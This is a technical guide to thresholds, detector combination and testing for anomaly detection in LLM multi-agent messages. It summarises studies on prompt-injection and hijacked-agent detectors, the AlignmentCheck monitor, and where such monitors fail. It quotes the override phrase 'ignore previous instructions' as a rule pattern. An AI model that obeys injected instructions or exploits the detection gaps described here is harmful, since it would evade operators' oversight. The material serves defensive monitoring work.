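The easiest way to choose a threshold is to start from the number of alerts that staff can review. If they can review 20 a day, the operator sets the threshold at the score that 20 of the 10,000 daily messages usually reach. If 9 of those 20 are anomalies, the other 11 are false alarms, which is a false-positive rate of 0.11%. The detector may not reach 90% recall at such a strict threshold, and the operator needs labeled anomalies to measure its recall.

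*Detecting bus delays and service anomalies in Niterói* (2026) used this method for bus trips. It flagged the top 5% of 22,605 trips, about 57 a day, because an operator could review that many. The 5% is therefore not an estimate of how many trips went wrong.

The operator should set the threshold using data from past days and then keep it fixed for a while. If the operator instead flagged the 20 most anomalous messages each day, staff would receive 20 alerts even when nothing was wrong, and only 20 when an intruder sent 200 bad orders.

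It also helps to fix the limit before testing any detector. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) does this for industrial plants, deriving the limit from how often the detector makes a decision. A detector that decides every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day, so a 1% false-positive rate means about 29 false alarms a day.

Alternatively, the operator can compare costs. Suppose that reviewing a false alert costs $5 and that one detector offers three thresholds:

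| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | False alerts | Missed anomalies | Daily cost if a miss costs $500 | Daily cost if a miss costs $100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 95% | 5% | 500 | 0.5 | $2,750 | $2,550 |
| Medium | 90% | 1% | 100 | 1 | $1,000 | $600 |
| High | 70% | 0.1% | 10 | 3 | $1,550 | $350 |

The medium threshold is cheapest if a missed anomaly costs $500, and the high threshold is cheapest if a miss costs $100. The cheapest threshold can produce more alerts than the team can review. At $500 a miss, the medium threshold is worth its 109 alerts a day, but a team that can review only 20 can't use it. The operator then has a good argument for more staff or a better detector.

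If the score is the probability that a message is anomalous, the best threshold follows directly from the costs:

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a false alarm costs $5 and a missed anomaly costs $500, the threshold is 5/505, or about 1%, so even a message that is 99% likely to be normal is worth reviewing.

This formula is easy to misuse by counting the base rate twice. *Risk-Calibrated Bayesian Streaming Intrusion Detection with SRE-Aligned Decisions* (2025) gives an example in which a false alert costs one minute and a missed intrusion costs ten. The formula above gives a threshold of 1/11, or 9%, but the paper gets 91% because its own formula includes an assumed base rate of 1%. The 91% threshold is right for a score computed as if attacks and normal events were equally common. If the score is a probability that already reflects how rare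 attacks are, that threshold counts their rarity twice and would let many attacks through.

AUROC doesn't measure how well a detector works at a particular threshold, because it averages over all thresholds, including many that would produce far too many alerts. Gao tested detectors that use a language model's activations to predict whether an agent will carry out an injected instruction. One had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold chosen for a 5% false-positive rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction. In a separate, exploratory test on predicting refusals, a change in training lowered the AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 but, at the threshold for a 10% false-positive rate, raised recall from 78% to 81% and reduced false alarms.

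### Thresholds from normal data

Few operators have enough labeled anomalies to compare thresholds by the consequences of their errors, but they can control the false-positive rate using only normal messages. *Energy-Efficient Hierarchical Federated Anomaly Detection for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2026) does this for sensors by setting the threshold at the 99th percentile of scores on normal data held out from training, so that about 1% of normal readings exceed it. The data must be held out because a model usually gives lower scores to its training data than to new data.

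Conformal anomaly detection is a more careful version of the same method. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, explain how it turns any anomaly score into a p-value:

p = (1 + number of held-out normal scores at least as high as the new score) / (1 + number of held-out normal scores)

Suppose the supplier has held out 999 normal orders, and four of them score at least as high as a new order. The new order's p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005. If the supplier flags every order with a p-value of 0.01 or less, it will flag at most 1% of normal orders on average. This holds for any detector, but a bad one will miss most anomalies.

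The p-value cannot be lower than 1/(n + 1) for n held-out messages. With 50 held-out orders, the lowest possible value is about 0.02, so a threshold of 0.01 would never flag anything.

The guarantee also holds only on average over the sets of normal messages the operator might have held out. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) shows that an unlucky set can produce too many false alarms for as long as the operator uses it. With 99 held-out orders and a target of 1%, there is a 14% chance that the real false-alarm rate is above 2%. Gao calculates how many independent normal cases are needed to be 95% confident that the rate is within a 5% or 10% target. The table extends the calculation to lower rates.

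| Target false-positive rate | Normal cases needed to meet it on average | Normal cases needed for 95% confidence |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

A buying agent that sends three orders a day needs 20 working weeks to produce 299 orders, not counting the orders used for training.

All of these figures assume that the held-out messages and the new normal message are exchangeable, meaning that if someone shuffled them together, nobody could tell which one was new. Drift breaks this assumption, and so does a quarterly restocking order when the held-out data contains no such orders.

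A faulty agent can raise a detector's false-positive rate above the level its threshold was set for. *GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) shows this in a simulated power grid where three agents sent each other numerical claims. One forecast supply and demand, one estimated voltages, and one, a very small language model, decided how to use batteries and wind farms. When no agent was faulty, thresholds set for false-positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10% gave rates of 1.17%, 5.07% and 9.96%. But at the 5% setting, the detector flagged 16.74% of the correct claims made at the same time as a faulty one. The claims describe physically linked quantities, so one false value makes the true ones look inconsistent. The detector was still good at detecting that something was wrong, but less good at identifying which claim was false.

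Gao's thresholds failed on new tasks, where those intended to give a 10% rate gave 18.7% to 20.0%. For the detector at 18.7%, chance alone would produce a rate that high less than 0.2% of the time, so the new tasks probably differed from the ones used to set the threshold.

Scores with few distinct values cause the opposite problem. *PrefixGuard* (2026), which warns that a language-model agent's run is about to fail, sorts runs into a limited number of risk levels. Its thresholds allowed a false-alarm rate of up to 10%, but in 25 of 48 tests it raised no alerts because so many successful runs had reached the highest risk level that flagging it would have exceeded the limit. In the clearest usable case, it caught 84% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 8.8%.

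An operator can also set a limit on the share of alerts that are false, which amounts to choosing the precision. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the day's m p-values from lowest to highest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most

(k / m) × tolerated share of false alerts

It then flags the k messages with the lowest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that this works on average with conformal p-values.

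However, the procedure needs a lot of normal data when anomalies are rare. To flag just the 10 anomalies among 10,000 messages while tolerating a 10% share of false alarms among the flags, it needs p-values of 0.0001 or less, which requires at least 9,999 held-out normal messages. Flagging a single anomaly would require ten times as many. In Bahi and Masrur's grid, a 10% target produced an average false-alarm share of 18%, and 47% while an agent was faulty.

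### One threshold or many

A shared threshold produces different false alarm rates for agents whose normal scores differ. The two buying agents discussed earlier both average 0.45, but the standard deviation is 0.02 for the steady agent and 0.08 for the erratic one. If their scores follow bell curves and they send equally many messages, a shared threshold of about 0.61 flags 1% of their combined normal messages, almost all of them from the erratic agent. A message from the steady agent has to score eight standard deviations above that agent's average to be flagged. Separate thresholds of 0.50 and 0.64 would flag 1% of each agent's normal messages.

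Bahi and Masrur measured this effect with six types of claim. When all six shared one set of normal scores, the overall false-positive rate was exactly 5%, as intended, but the rates for individual types ranged from 0.6% to 26.0%. An operator who checked only the overall rate would have missed this variation. With a separate set of normal scores for each type, the rates ranged from 4.8% to 7.7%.

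The bus study had a similar result. On the most disrupted day in its data, a shared threshold flagged 5.7% of trips, hardly more than usual, because some bus lines always had high scores and used up most of the alerts. Scaling the scores separately for each line raised the share of trips flagged that day to 29.3%.

Setting separate thresholds for different contexts can also change which cases staff review. In *Context-Aware Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection in Maritime Surveillance* (2026), a shared threshold flagged 234 cases of unusual ship traffic and separate thresholds flagged 292, but only 156 cases were on both lists.

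But separate thresholds need more data. Twenty agents with separate 1% thresholds need 299 held-out messages each for 95% confidence, or 5,980 in total. For agents with less data, the operator can adjust each agent's scores for their own average and spread, as before, and apply a shared threshold. The false-positive rates will still differ between agents if their score distributions have different shapes.

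False-positive rates can reasonably differ between agents. If one agent can spend $50,000 and another can only ask about stock, missing an anomaly is far more harmful for the first, so it should have a lower alert threshold.

### Combining detectors

The operator can flag a message if any, all or a majority of the detectors flag it. The table shows the results for three detectors, each with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, on the same 10,000 messages, assuming that their errors are independent.

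| Rule | Recall | False-positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One detector alone | 80% | 1% | 8.0 | 100 | 7% |
| Any of the three | 99% | 3% | 9.9 | 297 | 3% |
| Majority | 90% | 0.03% | 9.0 | 3 | 75% |
| All three | 51% | 0.0001% | 5.1 | 0.01 | 99.8% |

The majority rule's excellent result here assumes that the detectors are independent, which real detectors rarely are. If all three always make the same mistakes, a majority vote is no better than one detector. *VSCOUT* (2026), a method for industrial monitoring, flags a case when at least two of its four checks do. Two of these checks often raise false alarms together, so the paper supplements its formula with a test on normal data.

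A majority vote also works badly when each detector looks for something different, which is usually the reason for having several. The supplier's range check catches an order for 10,000 cartridges, and its hourly count catches the afternoon of repeated orders. Neither would get a second vote, so a majority vote would let both through. It makes more sense to flag a message when any one detector flags it, but the operator then has to divide the permitted false alarms among the detectors. To keep the total false alarm rate at 1%, three detectors can have a rate of about 0.33% each.

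Under that rule, one bad detector can make the whole system unreliable. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) combined detectors of AI-generated images and found that taking the highest score was 72% accurate, because one detector wrongly flagged hundreds of real images. Averaging the scores was 87% accurate, a majority vote 86%, and a learned combination about 95%.

Detectors that often raise false alarms can still be useful if their flags count for less. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* compared several ways to combine security alerts. Adding up the scores caught 61% of attacks with 399 false alarms a day. Counting how many independent detectors had fired caught 58% with 78 false alarms a day. Giving more weight to detection rules that rarely fire caught 62% with 30 a day. Operators can easily apply this weighting to agents' messages, since measuring how often each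 check fires requires no labels.

A cascade runs the detectors in sequence. The most precise rules flag messages on their own, and a slower detector classifies the rest.

### A test on language-model agents' messages

Gosmar and Dahl compared these ways of combining detectors in the November 2026 version of their study. They used 1,000 messages of the kind that language-model agents might exchange, all written by the language model Grok 4.7. Half were attacks: 200 prompt injections, 100 attempts to extract data, 100 hallucinations, 50 misuses of tools and 50 cases of false identity. Many of the harmless messages were deliberately difficult, such as a message that quotes an attack to discuss it.

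The prototype has three detectors. The first is a set of rules, made up of four text patterns that search for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" or words such as "password". The second is a behavioral check that looks for bursts of messages, repeated probing and unusual length. The third is a language model that scores each message's risk from 0 to 1 for each type of attack. It flags a message that scores at least 0.7 for prompt injection or 0.5 for any other type. The researchers tried two small models for this detector, Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3 8B.

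| Detectors | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rules alone | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Behavioral check alone | 0.06 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Gemma alone | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Gemma, any of the three flags | 0.84 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Gemma and rules must both flag | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Gemma, majority of the three | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
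| Gemma, cascade | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Qwen alone | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Qwen, any of the three flags | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Qwen and rules must both flag | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.33 |
| Qwen, majority of the three | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.33 |
| Qwen, cascade | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.62 |

No combination improved on Gemma alone. The rules and the behavioral check found no attack that Gemma had missed, and the rules added 27 false alarms. The two checks helped Qwen, which had missed many more attacks than Gemma. Together they caught 59 of those attacks but added 47 false alarms. Requiring agreement between checks discarded most of either model's detections, because the rules caught none of the attacks that the researchers had classed as medium or hard.

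In the cascade, only two of the four patterns could flag a message on their own. One matches requests for sensitive files, and the other matches attempts to switch off safety features. Gosmar and Dahl chose these two before counting any results. The two patterns flagged 89 messages without the language model, and the cascade's results were identical to Gemma's.

The patterns were less precise than this suggests. With Qwen, the cascade caught 15 more attacks than the model alone but raised 12 more false alarms. At least 12 of the 500 harmless messages therefore matched one of the two patterns, and Gemma evidently flagged those messages on its own. A rule should act alone only if it almost never matches a normal message in the operator's own traffic.

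Much of Qwen's weakness came from its thresholds. Gosmar and Dahl chose new thresholds by maximizing F1 on half of the messages and tested them on the other half. Qwen's best thresholds, which were 60% of the original ones, raised its F1 from 0.56 to 0.80 and its recall from 0.40 to 0.69, while its false-positive rate rose from 1.6% to 4.1%. Gemma's F1 rose only from 0.88 to 0.89. Comparing language models at the same fixed thresholds can therefore be badly misleading.

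Half the messages in this test were attacks, which affects the choice of threshold as well as the results. With 10 anomalies in 10,000 messages, Qwen's new thresholds would lower its precision from 2.4% to 1.7%. Even Gemma, with a precision of 0.88 in the test, would reach only about 0.7%. The thresholds that maximize F1 when half of all messages are attacks are much too low when one in 1,000 is. (The next section covers the measured precision of hijack detectors when attacks are rare.)

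Speed is another obstacle. The rules and the behavioral check took less than 0.1 milliseconds for nearly every message. On a laptop, Qwen averaged 5.6 seconds per message and Gemma 9.5, so Gemma would need 26 hours to process one day's 10,000 messages. The cascade wouldn't save much of that time in practice, because precise rules rarely fire when attacks are rare.

Nearly all of the 1,000 messages stood alone, so the behavioral check had little to analyze. Gosmar and Dahl therefore tested it on 100 longer conversations, without the language model. It caught 40 of the 50 adversarial conversations but also flagged 25 of the 50 benign ones. All 25 contained legitimate repeated questions, which the check can't distinguish from probing because it ignores what the words mean. The rules caught 23 adversarial conversations with no false alarms, including all 10 in which the attacker switched senders,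 which were the 10 the behavioral check missed. Flagging a conversation if either detector flagged it caught all 50, but the 25 false alarms remained. The researchers recommend passing the behavioral check's result to the language model or the coordinating agent as information rather than as a verdict.

The study can't show how well these detectors would work on real messages. A language model wrote the attacks, which may make them easier for another language model to recognize. The test also put the rules at a disadvantage, since the medium and hard attacks mostly lack the phrases that the patterns search for, while some harmless messages were deliberately written to include them. Two people who checked 100 of the labels agreed with nearly all of them, so labeling errors are a smaller concern.

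For the supplier, the most important limitation is that the rules were text patterns, not numerical limits. Their F1 of 0.38 is not evidence of how well a rule that rejects quantities above 500 would work. Such a rule catches every order for 10,000 cartridges, however the agent words it. A language model that reads "please send 10,000 filter cartridges" without the order history is unlikely to flag it. Numerical limits might therefore improve a good model's detection much more than these patterns did.

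The supplier could also reverse the roles and have the language model read only the orders that a fast numerical detector flags. Reading 109 flagged messages would take Gemma about 17 minutes a day instead of 26 hours. If Gemma's error rates stayed the same and were independent of the first detector's, about 7.5 true alerts and 11 false ones would remain, for a precision of 40%. That is probably optimistic, because Gemma may also flag the orders that the first detector flags by mistake. Gemma would also need the agent's past orders in its prompt to judge whether a quantity is unusual.

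## Testing a detector before relying on it

The 40% precision in the last example depends on error rates that Gosmar and Dahl measured on messages written for a test. The supplier needs error rates for its own agents' messages, which it can get by replaying recorded traffic with faults inserted.

### Replaying traffic and inserting faults

A replay feeds recorded messages to the detector in their original order and with their original times, so that hourly counts and running sums behave as they would in use. If someone has checked that the messages are normal, every flag is a false alarm. To measure recall, the operator changes some messages in known ways and counts how many of the changed messages the detector flags.

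Changing a recorded message doesn't change the recorded replies to it. If the operator raises an order from 100 cartridges to 1,000, the recorded reply still confirms 100, and a detector that reads both messages will find a contradiction that a real fault would not cause. When replies matter, it is better to run the agents in a test environment and alter their messages in transit.

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied message faults in more than 29,000 runs of language-model agents. A program between sender and receiver dropped, delayed, duplicated or altered messages. Messages in clean runs passed through the same program, so the fault was the only difference. The researchers also recorded which faults took effect, because some runs ended before the agents reached the message the program was going to alter. Counting such a fault as missed would make the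 detector look worse than it is.

The labels should come from the inserted fault, not the task's outcome, because a task can succeed despite a fault. Of the 15,882 faults that took effect, 80.2% ended in failure. Among the failures with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong, and this rose to 76.2% when the fault removed part of a message's content. Every test should therefore include messages with missing or changed fields.

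The size of each fault matters as much as its type. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted ten types of fault into five applications built from language-model agents, and paired each faulty run with a clean run on the same input. They specified the size of each fault, such as a delay of about 15 seconds or an output more than 1.3 times its clean size, and an automatic check compared the two runs to confirm that the fault had left the expected trace. A 15-second delay in a tool's reply added a median of 15.0 seconds to the measured time. The same delay in another agent's reply changed the measured time by anywhere from −3 to +26 seconds, because that agent's own working time varied so much. A detector that uses only response times cannot reliably find a delay hidden by this variation.

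Zhang and colleagues removed all markers of the inserted faults before testing any diagnosis method, a step that is easy to forget. The software in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can select a fault by sender, receiver, channel and phase of work, and it marks the affected record as faulty. The mark is useful for scoring the test, but a model trained on those records could learn to look for the mark rather than the fault.

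A test should cover accidents as well as attacks. According to *CatchBench* (2026), the published tests of graph-based detectors such as G-Safeguard and SentinelAgent all focus on attacks rather than accidental failures, such as an agent relying on out-of-date data.

### Keeping training and test data apart

Setting aside a random fifth of the messages is the simplest way to get test data, but it usually makes a detector look better than it is. Training on earlier messages and testing on later ones avoids this. Suppose the price of cartridges rises in March. A random split puts some of the March orders in the training data, so the detector has already been trained on the new price when it is tested. In real use, the first orders at the new price would arrive before the detector had been trained on any like them.

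Tasks can leak in the same way. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) measured the effect on sessions in which language-model agents used tools for 80 tasks, such as managing files or a calendar. The data had 605 normal sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker had manipulated the tools' inputs, outputs or both. One detector used only the tool's name, the length of its response and a number computed from the inputs. Its AUROC was 0.898 with a random split but 0.640 when the test used only new tasks. Different tasks use different tools, so the detector had partly learned to recognize the tasks. The AUROC of a detector that used text embeddings of the inputs and responses fell less, from 0.992 to 0.891.

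The study also found that message content improved detection. On new tasks, a graph neural network reached 0.640 without content and 0.917 with it. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, reached 0.975 with the same embeddings and no graph. The energy simulations showed a similar gap between detectors with and without message content.

These results may overstate how well the text detectors work. All the attacked sessions came from one language model and the normal ones from eight, so a detector could score better by recognizing that model's writing style. In one test, the graph neural network caught 87% of sessions in which the attacker had changed both inputs and outputs, but only 37% of the 57 sessions with changed inputs alone. The supplier's concern, an altered quantity in an order, is a change to inputs alone, and a numerical baseline is better suited to finding it.

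The test data should also include some tools that are absent from the training data, because agents gain new tools over time. LumiMAS, for example, raised far more false alarms once the agents it monitored had a new tool.

### A test for the buying agent

Suppose the supplier has two years of orders from the buying agent, at three per working day, and has checked them against approved purchase requests. It uses the first 750 to compute the baseline, the next 300 to set the threshold, and the last 450 to test the detector. The test orders cover about seven months, so they include at least two quarterly restocking periods.

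The detector flags ordinary orders of 130 or more, three standard deviations above the average of 100, and has a separate baseline for restocking. The supplier first replays the 450 orders unchanged to count false alarms. It then picks 100 ordinary orders at random and multiplies their quantities and totals by a fixed factor. Each altered order gets its own replay, since a bad order left in the history could affect the scores of later ones. If the agent's orders follow a bell curve, the supplier should expect roughly these results:

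| Quantity multiplied by | Average altered order | Expected recall |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.1 | 110 | 3% |
| 1.3 | 130 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 150 | 91% |
| 2 | 200 | Over 99.9% |

A test with equal numbers of all four sizes would give a recall of 61%, while a test with only doubled orders would give nearly 100%. Either figure is hard to interpret unless the supplier also reports the sizes used in the test.

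The supplier should insert other faults too:

- an order in which the quantity changes from cartridges to boxes but the total stays the same
- a price of $0.40 with a matching total
- a new delivery address in the text
- an afternoon of repeated orders
- quantities that grow by 2% a week

The last two are patterns, so the supplier should count each as one event and record how many orders pass before the first flag.

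If one order in 1,000 is anomalous, 450 orders will usually contain none, so the supplier can't measure precision directly. It has to measure recall and the false-positive rate separately and apply the precision formula. If the detector flags 2 of the 450 normal orders, a rate of 0.44%, and catches 91% of the orders that are 1.5 times too large, its precision would be 17%. But with only two false alarms, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 1.6%, which would put precision between 63% and 5%. Inserting more faults would not narrow this range much, because the uncertainty comes from the small number of normal orders.

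With 20 buying agents, the supplier would have more normal orders. It should still report each agent's results separately, because an overall false-positive rate can hide large differences between agents.

### MAADBench: 25 detectors on the same runs

*MAADBENCH* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one behind AutoSpec) compared 25 detectors on the same runs of language-model agents. The agents solve puzzles to escape a virtual room. One agent picks out the real clue and instrument from among fakes, a second solves the clue, and a third applies the answer to the instrument. In the hardest rooms, a fourth agent decides which puzzle to solve next. The agents send each other structured messages that include a short explanation.

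In one room, the clue contains two short computer programs that lead to the answer 1,000,016 kelvin. The agents have to add this to a thermometer's reading of 88°C, which gives 1,000,104°C. Another thermometer shows −218°C although the room feels comfortable, so it must be a fake.

A program generates each room together with the correct answers, so it can label every action as right or wrong without a human or a language model judging it. It can also generate new rooms and runs whenever new models appear. Ma and colleagues created 200 rooms and collected 5,200 runs from five models for $394. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, completing 48% of its rooms, and GPT-4.1 did worst, completing 17%.

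A subset of these runs contained 17,180 actions, and the detectors had to find the roughly one-fifth that were wrong. The table gives the AUROC of all 25 detectors. The researchers asked four sizes of Gemma 4, a family of open language models, to judge the actions.

| Labels available | Detectors and AUROC |
|---|---|
| None (unsupervised) | Gemma 4 E4B 0.60, Gemma 4 31B 0.59, Gemma 4 E2B 0.56, isolation forest 0.54, Gemma 4 26B 0.54, nearest neighbors 0.49, local outlier factor 0.38 |
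| Normal actions only (one-class) | DOMINANT 0.70, one-class support vector machine 0.60, DeepSVDD 0.59, autoencoder 0.51, TAM 0.42, BlindGuard 0.42 |
| A few anomalies (semi-supervised) | DeepSAD 0.80, G-Safeguard 0.80, DevNet 0.79, Gemma 4 31B 0.63, Gemma 4 26B 0.61, Gemma 4 E4B 0.59, Gemma 4 E2B 0.57, GGAD 0.52 |
| All (supervised) | XGBoost 0.88, random forest 0.86, G-Safeguard 0.83, support vector machine 0.80 |

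In the semi-supervised group, the Gemma models received three normal and three anomalous examples, and the other detectors received labels for 5% of the anomalies. Those few labels made a large difference. DOMINANT, an autoencoder that rebuilds a graph of the agents and their messages, was the best one-class detector but scored only 0.70. Three detectors scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rate wrong actions as more normal than correct ones.

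The trained detectors' scores are probably somewhat too high. The researchers split the data at random by action, so actions from the same run could appear in both training and test data. Many detectors also used the text of all earlier steps in the run, which makes those actions even more alike.

The F1 scores depend on information an operator would not have, because the researchers set each threshold using the true number of anomalies in the test data. Even with this information, XGBoost had an F1 of only 0.59, and its results imply that it flagged about 9% of correct actions. If 1% of actions were wrong, only about one flag in 16 would be right.

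Mistakes in choosing the next puzzle were the hardest to detect, with an average AUROC of 0.51 across all the detectors. In the hardest rooms, solving one puzzle can lock the instruments needed for others, so a choice that looks harmless can make the room impossible to finish several moves later. Labels helped a lot with these mistakes. XGBoost, which was trained on labels, reached 0.87, while the Gemma models without examples scored between 0.19 and 0.36.

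The first error in a chain was also hard to find. When one mistake led to others in the same puzzle, XGBoost detected 38% of the first errors, 65% of the middle ones and 67% of the last ones. An investigator will therefore often have to work backwards from the flagged action to find the cause.

The detectors generally did better when DeepSeek-R1 ran the agents and worse when GPT models did. The AUROC of the largest Gemma detector, when given examples, varied by nearly 0.38 across models. Detectors trained with labels varied much less.

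The models also make different mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 never chose a wrong puzzle but picked the real clue only 46% of the time. GPT-5.4 picked the real clue 98% of the time but chose an acceptable puzzle only 66% of the time. An operator who changes the model behind an agent should therefore repeat the test, even if the new model is better overall.

Most of the anomalies in MAADBench are reasoning errors or the consequences of earlier errors, not manipulated numbers. The rooms also differ so much that an agent's past answers are a poor guide to its next one, which probably explains part of the poor results without labels. The buying agent is an easier case because its orders are usually close to 100 units. MAADBench provides good evidence that detectors struggle to find faulty reasoning, but little about how well a baseline would detect an order for 1,000 cartridges.

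### Rare attacks, new tools and new benchmarks

In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested detectors of hijacked agents, meaning agents that follow an injected instruction, under conditions closer to everyday use. They first reviewed 11 published evaluations of detectors for compromised or misbehaving agents. In test sets that mixed normal and anomalous cases, between 16% and 86% of the cases were anomalous. None of the evaluations varied this share, and six did not test on data from a second source.

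The training data consisted of 12,536 artificial runs, which Pinjari (2026) describes in *AgentDrift*. A language model generated the runs, which cover email, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine. Some contain attacks that failed. Others are harmless but resemble attacks, such as a run in which the agent must handle a genuine security warning.

One detector combined how often the agent called each tool with ten measures of its behavior, such as the number of steps and the length of the tools' responses. The researchers set its threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. Despite its AUROC of 0.879, the detector's precision at that threshold would be only 0.076 if 2% of sessions were hijacked. In 1,000 sessions, it would catch about 15 of the 20 hijacked ones and raise about 188 false alarms.

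Precision would also depend on the kind of normal session, falling from 0.117 if all the normal sessions were plainly harmless to 0.039 if they all resembled attacks. The supplier's restocking orders are a similar case, so the supplier should report their false-positive rate separately from that of ordinary orders.

Abbasi and colleagues hid some or all tool names during the test to measure the effect of new tools. The table gives the AUROC of four detectors at the two extremes.

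| Detector uses | All tools known | No tools known |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sequence of tools, and behavior | 0.936 | 0.674 |
| The same, with some tools hidden during training | 0.943 | 0.794 |
| Count of each tool, and behavior | 0.879 | 0.787 |
| Behavior only | 0.830 | 0.830 |

Excluding the version trained with some tools hidden, the detectors' ranking reversed completely as more tool calls involved unknown tools. The order began to change when about half of the calls did. The sequence detector had a special input for unknown tools, but its training data contained none, so training never made that input useful. Its false-positive rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. Hiding some tools during training kept the rate between about 5% and 7%, with no loss of accuracy on known tools.

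All five detectors trained on AgentDrift did no better than guessing on AgentDojo, the test environment mentioned earlier, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. When the researchers trained the same designs on AgentDojo, they scored between 0.74 and 0.996 on new tasks, so the AgentDojo data did contain the information needed to detect the attacks.

The detectors had probably learned how each data set was made. A detector based on the words in each run reached 0.999 on AgentDrift and 0.520 on AgentDojo. In AgentDrift, the word "2026" appeared in 74% of ordinary harmless runs but in fewer than 5% of attacked ones. In AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6% of hijacked runs and in no harmless ones. Searching for those phrases, with no training, gave an AUROC of 0.998.

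*DriftNet* (2026) presents a detector trained and tested only on AgentDrift. Abbasi and colleagues rebuilt the detector because the original code was not available. Their version scored 0.998 on AgentDrift and 0.481 on AgentDojo.

AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, did work on both data sets. It gives a language model the user's request and the agent's actions so far, then asks it whether the latest action serves a goal the user did not set. It needs no training on either data set, and it does not read the tools' responses, which contain the attacker's text. Its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. These scores may be slightly high, because Meta had also used AgentDojo to evaluate the monitor.

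AlignmentCheck still raised many false alarms. With Llama, it flagged 90% of hijacked sessions and 17% of harmless ones, which gives a precision of 0.096 if 2% of sessions are hijacked. With Claude, it flagged 4% of harmless AgentDojo sessions, for a precision of 0.32, but on AgentDrift it flagged 31% of normal sessions and its precision fell to 0.054. A monitor that does well on one set of normal sessions may therefore do badly on another, even if it was trained on neither.

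### Why single papers report higher scores

Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, report much better results than MAADBench. They collected 4,275 runs of a stock-market assistant and 894 runs of a research and writing assistant, both made up of several language-model agents. XGBoost classified 98% of the stock-market runs and 95% of the writing runs correctly. A one-class model was right on 96% and 90%. An isolation forest, which was barely better than guessing in MAADBench, was right on 89% of both.

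The main reason is probably how Pathak and colleagues defined an anomaly. A script labeled a run anomalous if it called any agent or tool more than once, recorded an error or left the path that an expert had specified. The detectors' inputs included the total number of steps and the number of distinct steps. If the total is larger, the run has repeated a step, so a detector can recover much of the labeling rule by comparing the two counts. Both counts were among the most important inputs for the best models.

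More than 60% of the runs were anomalous, so a detector that flagged every run would be more than 60% accurate. (The published counts of normal and anomalous stock-market runs add up to 4,725, not 4,275, presumably because of two swapped digits.) The few anomalies that the models missed were mostly short runs that took a wrong path without repeating a step or causing an error. These runs are closer to the reasoning errors in MAADBench.

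The high and low scores are compatible because detectors do well when anomalies change something easy to measure and the test data resembles the training data. The table shows how AUROC changed when one of these conditions no longer held.

| Detector | Easier test | Harder test | What changed |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Words in each run | 0.999 | 0.520 | Different benchmark |
| Tool names and response lengths | 0.898 | 0.640 | New tasks |
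| Sequence of tools, and behavior | 0.936 | 0.674 | All tools unknown |
| G-Safeguard | 0.95 to 1 | 0.83 | Mostly reasoning errors instead of attacks |
| BlindGuard | 0.56 to 0.94 | 0.42 | Mostly reasoning errors instead of attacks |

The last two rows compare separate studies, so other differences may have contributed. The first three rows are better evidence because in each, the same researchers tested the same kind of detector under both conditions.

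An operator can catch some misleading scores by testing a trivial rule alongside the detector. Naagarajan and Streif studied methods for identifying the step at which an agent's run went wrong. On their data, always naming the last step was correct 67% to 96% of the time, because the people or programs that labeled the runs had usually chosen that step. On only the failures whose decisive step they could confirm by replaying the run, the rule did little better than chance. For the buying agent, the range check and the robust score can serve as the trivial rules. A learned model is worth maintaining only if it catches faults that these rules miss at the same false-positive rate.

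Few studies test detectors against an adversary who adapts to them, so recall against such an adversary may be lower than even a careful test suggests.

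## Responding to flags and updating the baseline

A flag means only that a message is unusual. The supplier still has to decide what to do with the order, and sometimes whether the agent's baseline is out of date.

### Six responses

The table lists the supplier's options from mildest to most severe.

| Response | Cost if the order is genuine | Weakness if it is not | Best used for |
|---|---|---|---|
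| Log the flag | Almost none | The order goes through | Small, reversible orders |
| Ask the agent to confirm | A short delay | An intruder can confirm | Likely slips, such as a wrong unit |
| Hold the order | A longer delay | Other orders still go through | Payments and other steps that are hard to undo |
| Send it to a person | Delay and staff time | The person may approve it | Unclear cases that involve real money |
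| Limit the agent | Large genuine orders have to wait | Small bad orders still pass | Repeated or unexplained flags |
| Exclude the agent | All its work stops | Its earlier orders remain in force | Strong evidence of an intruder or serious fault |

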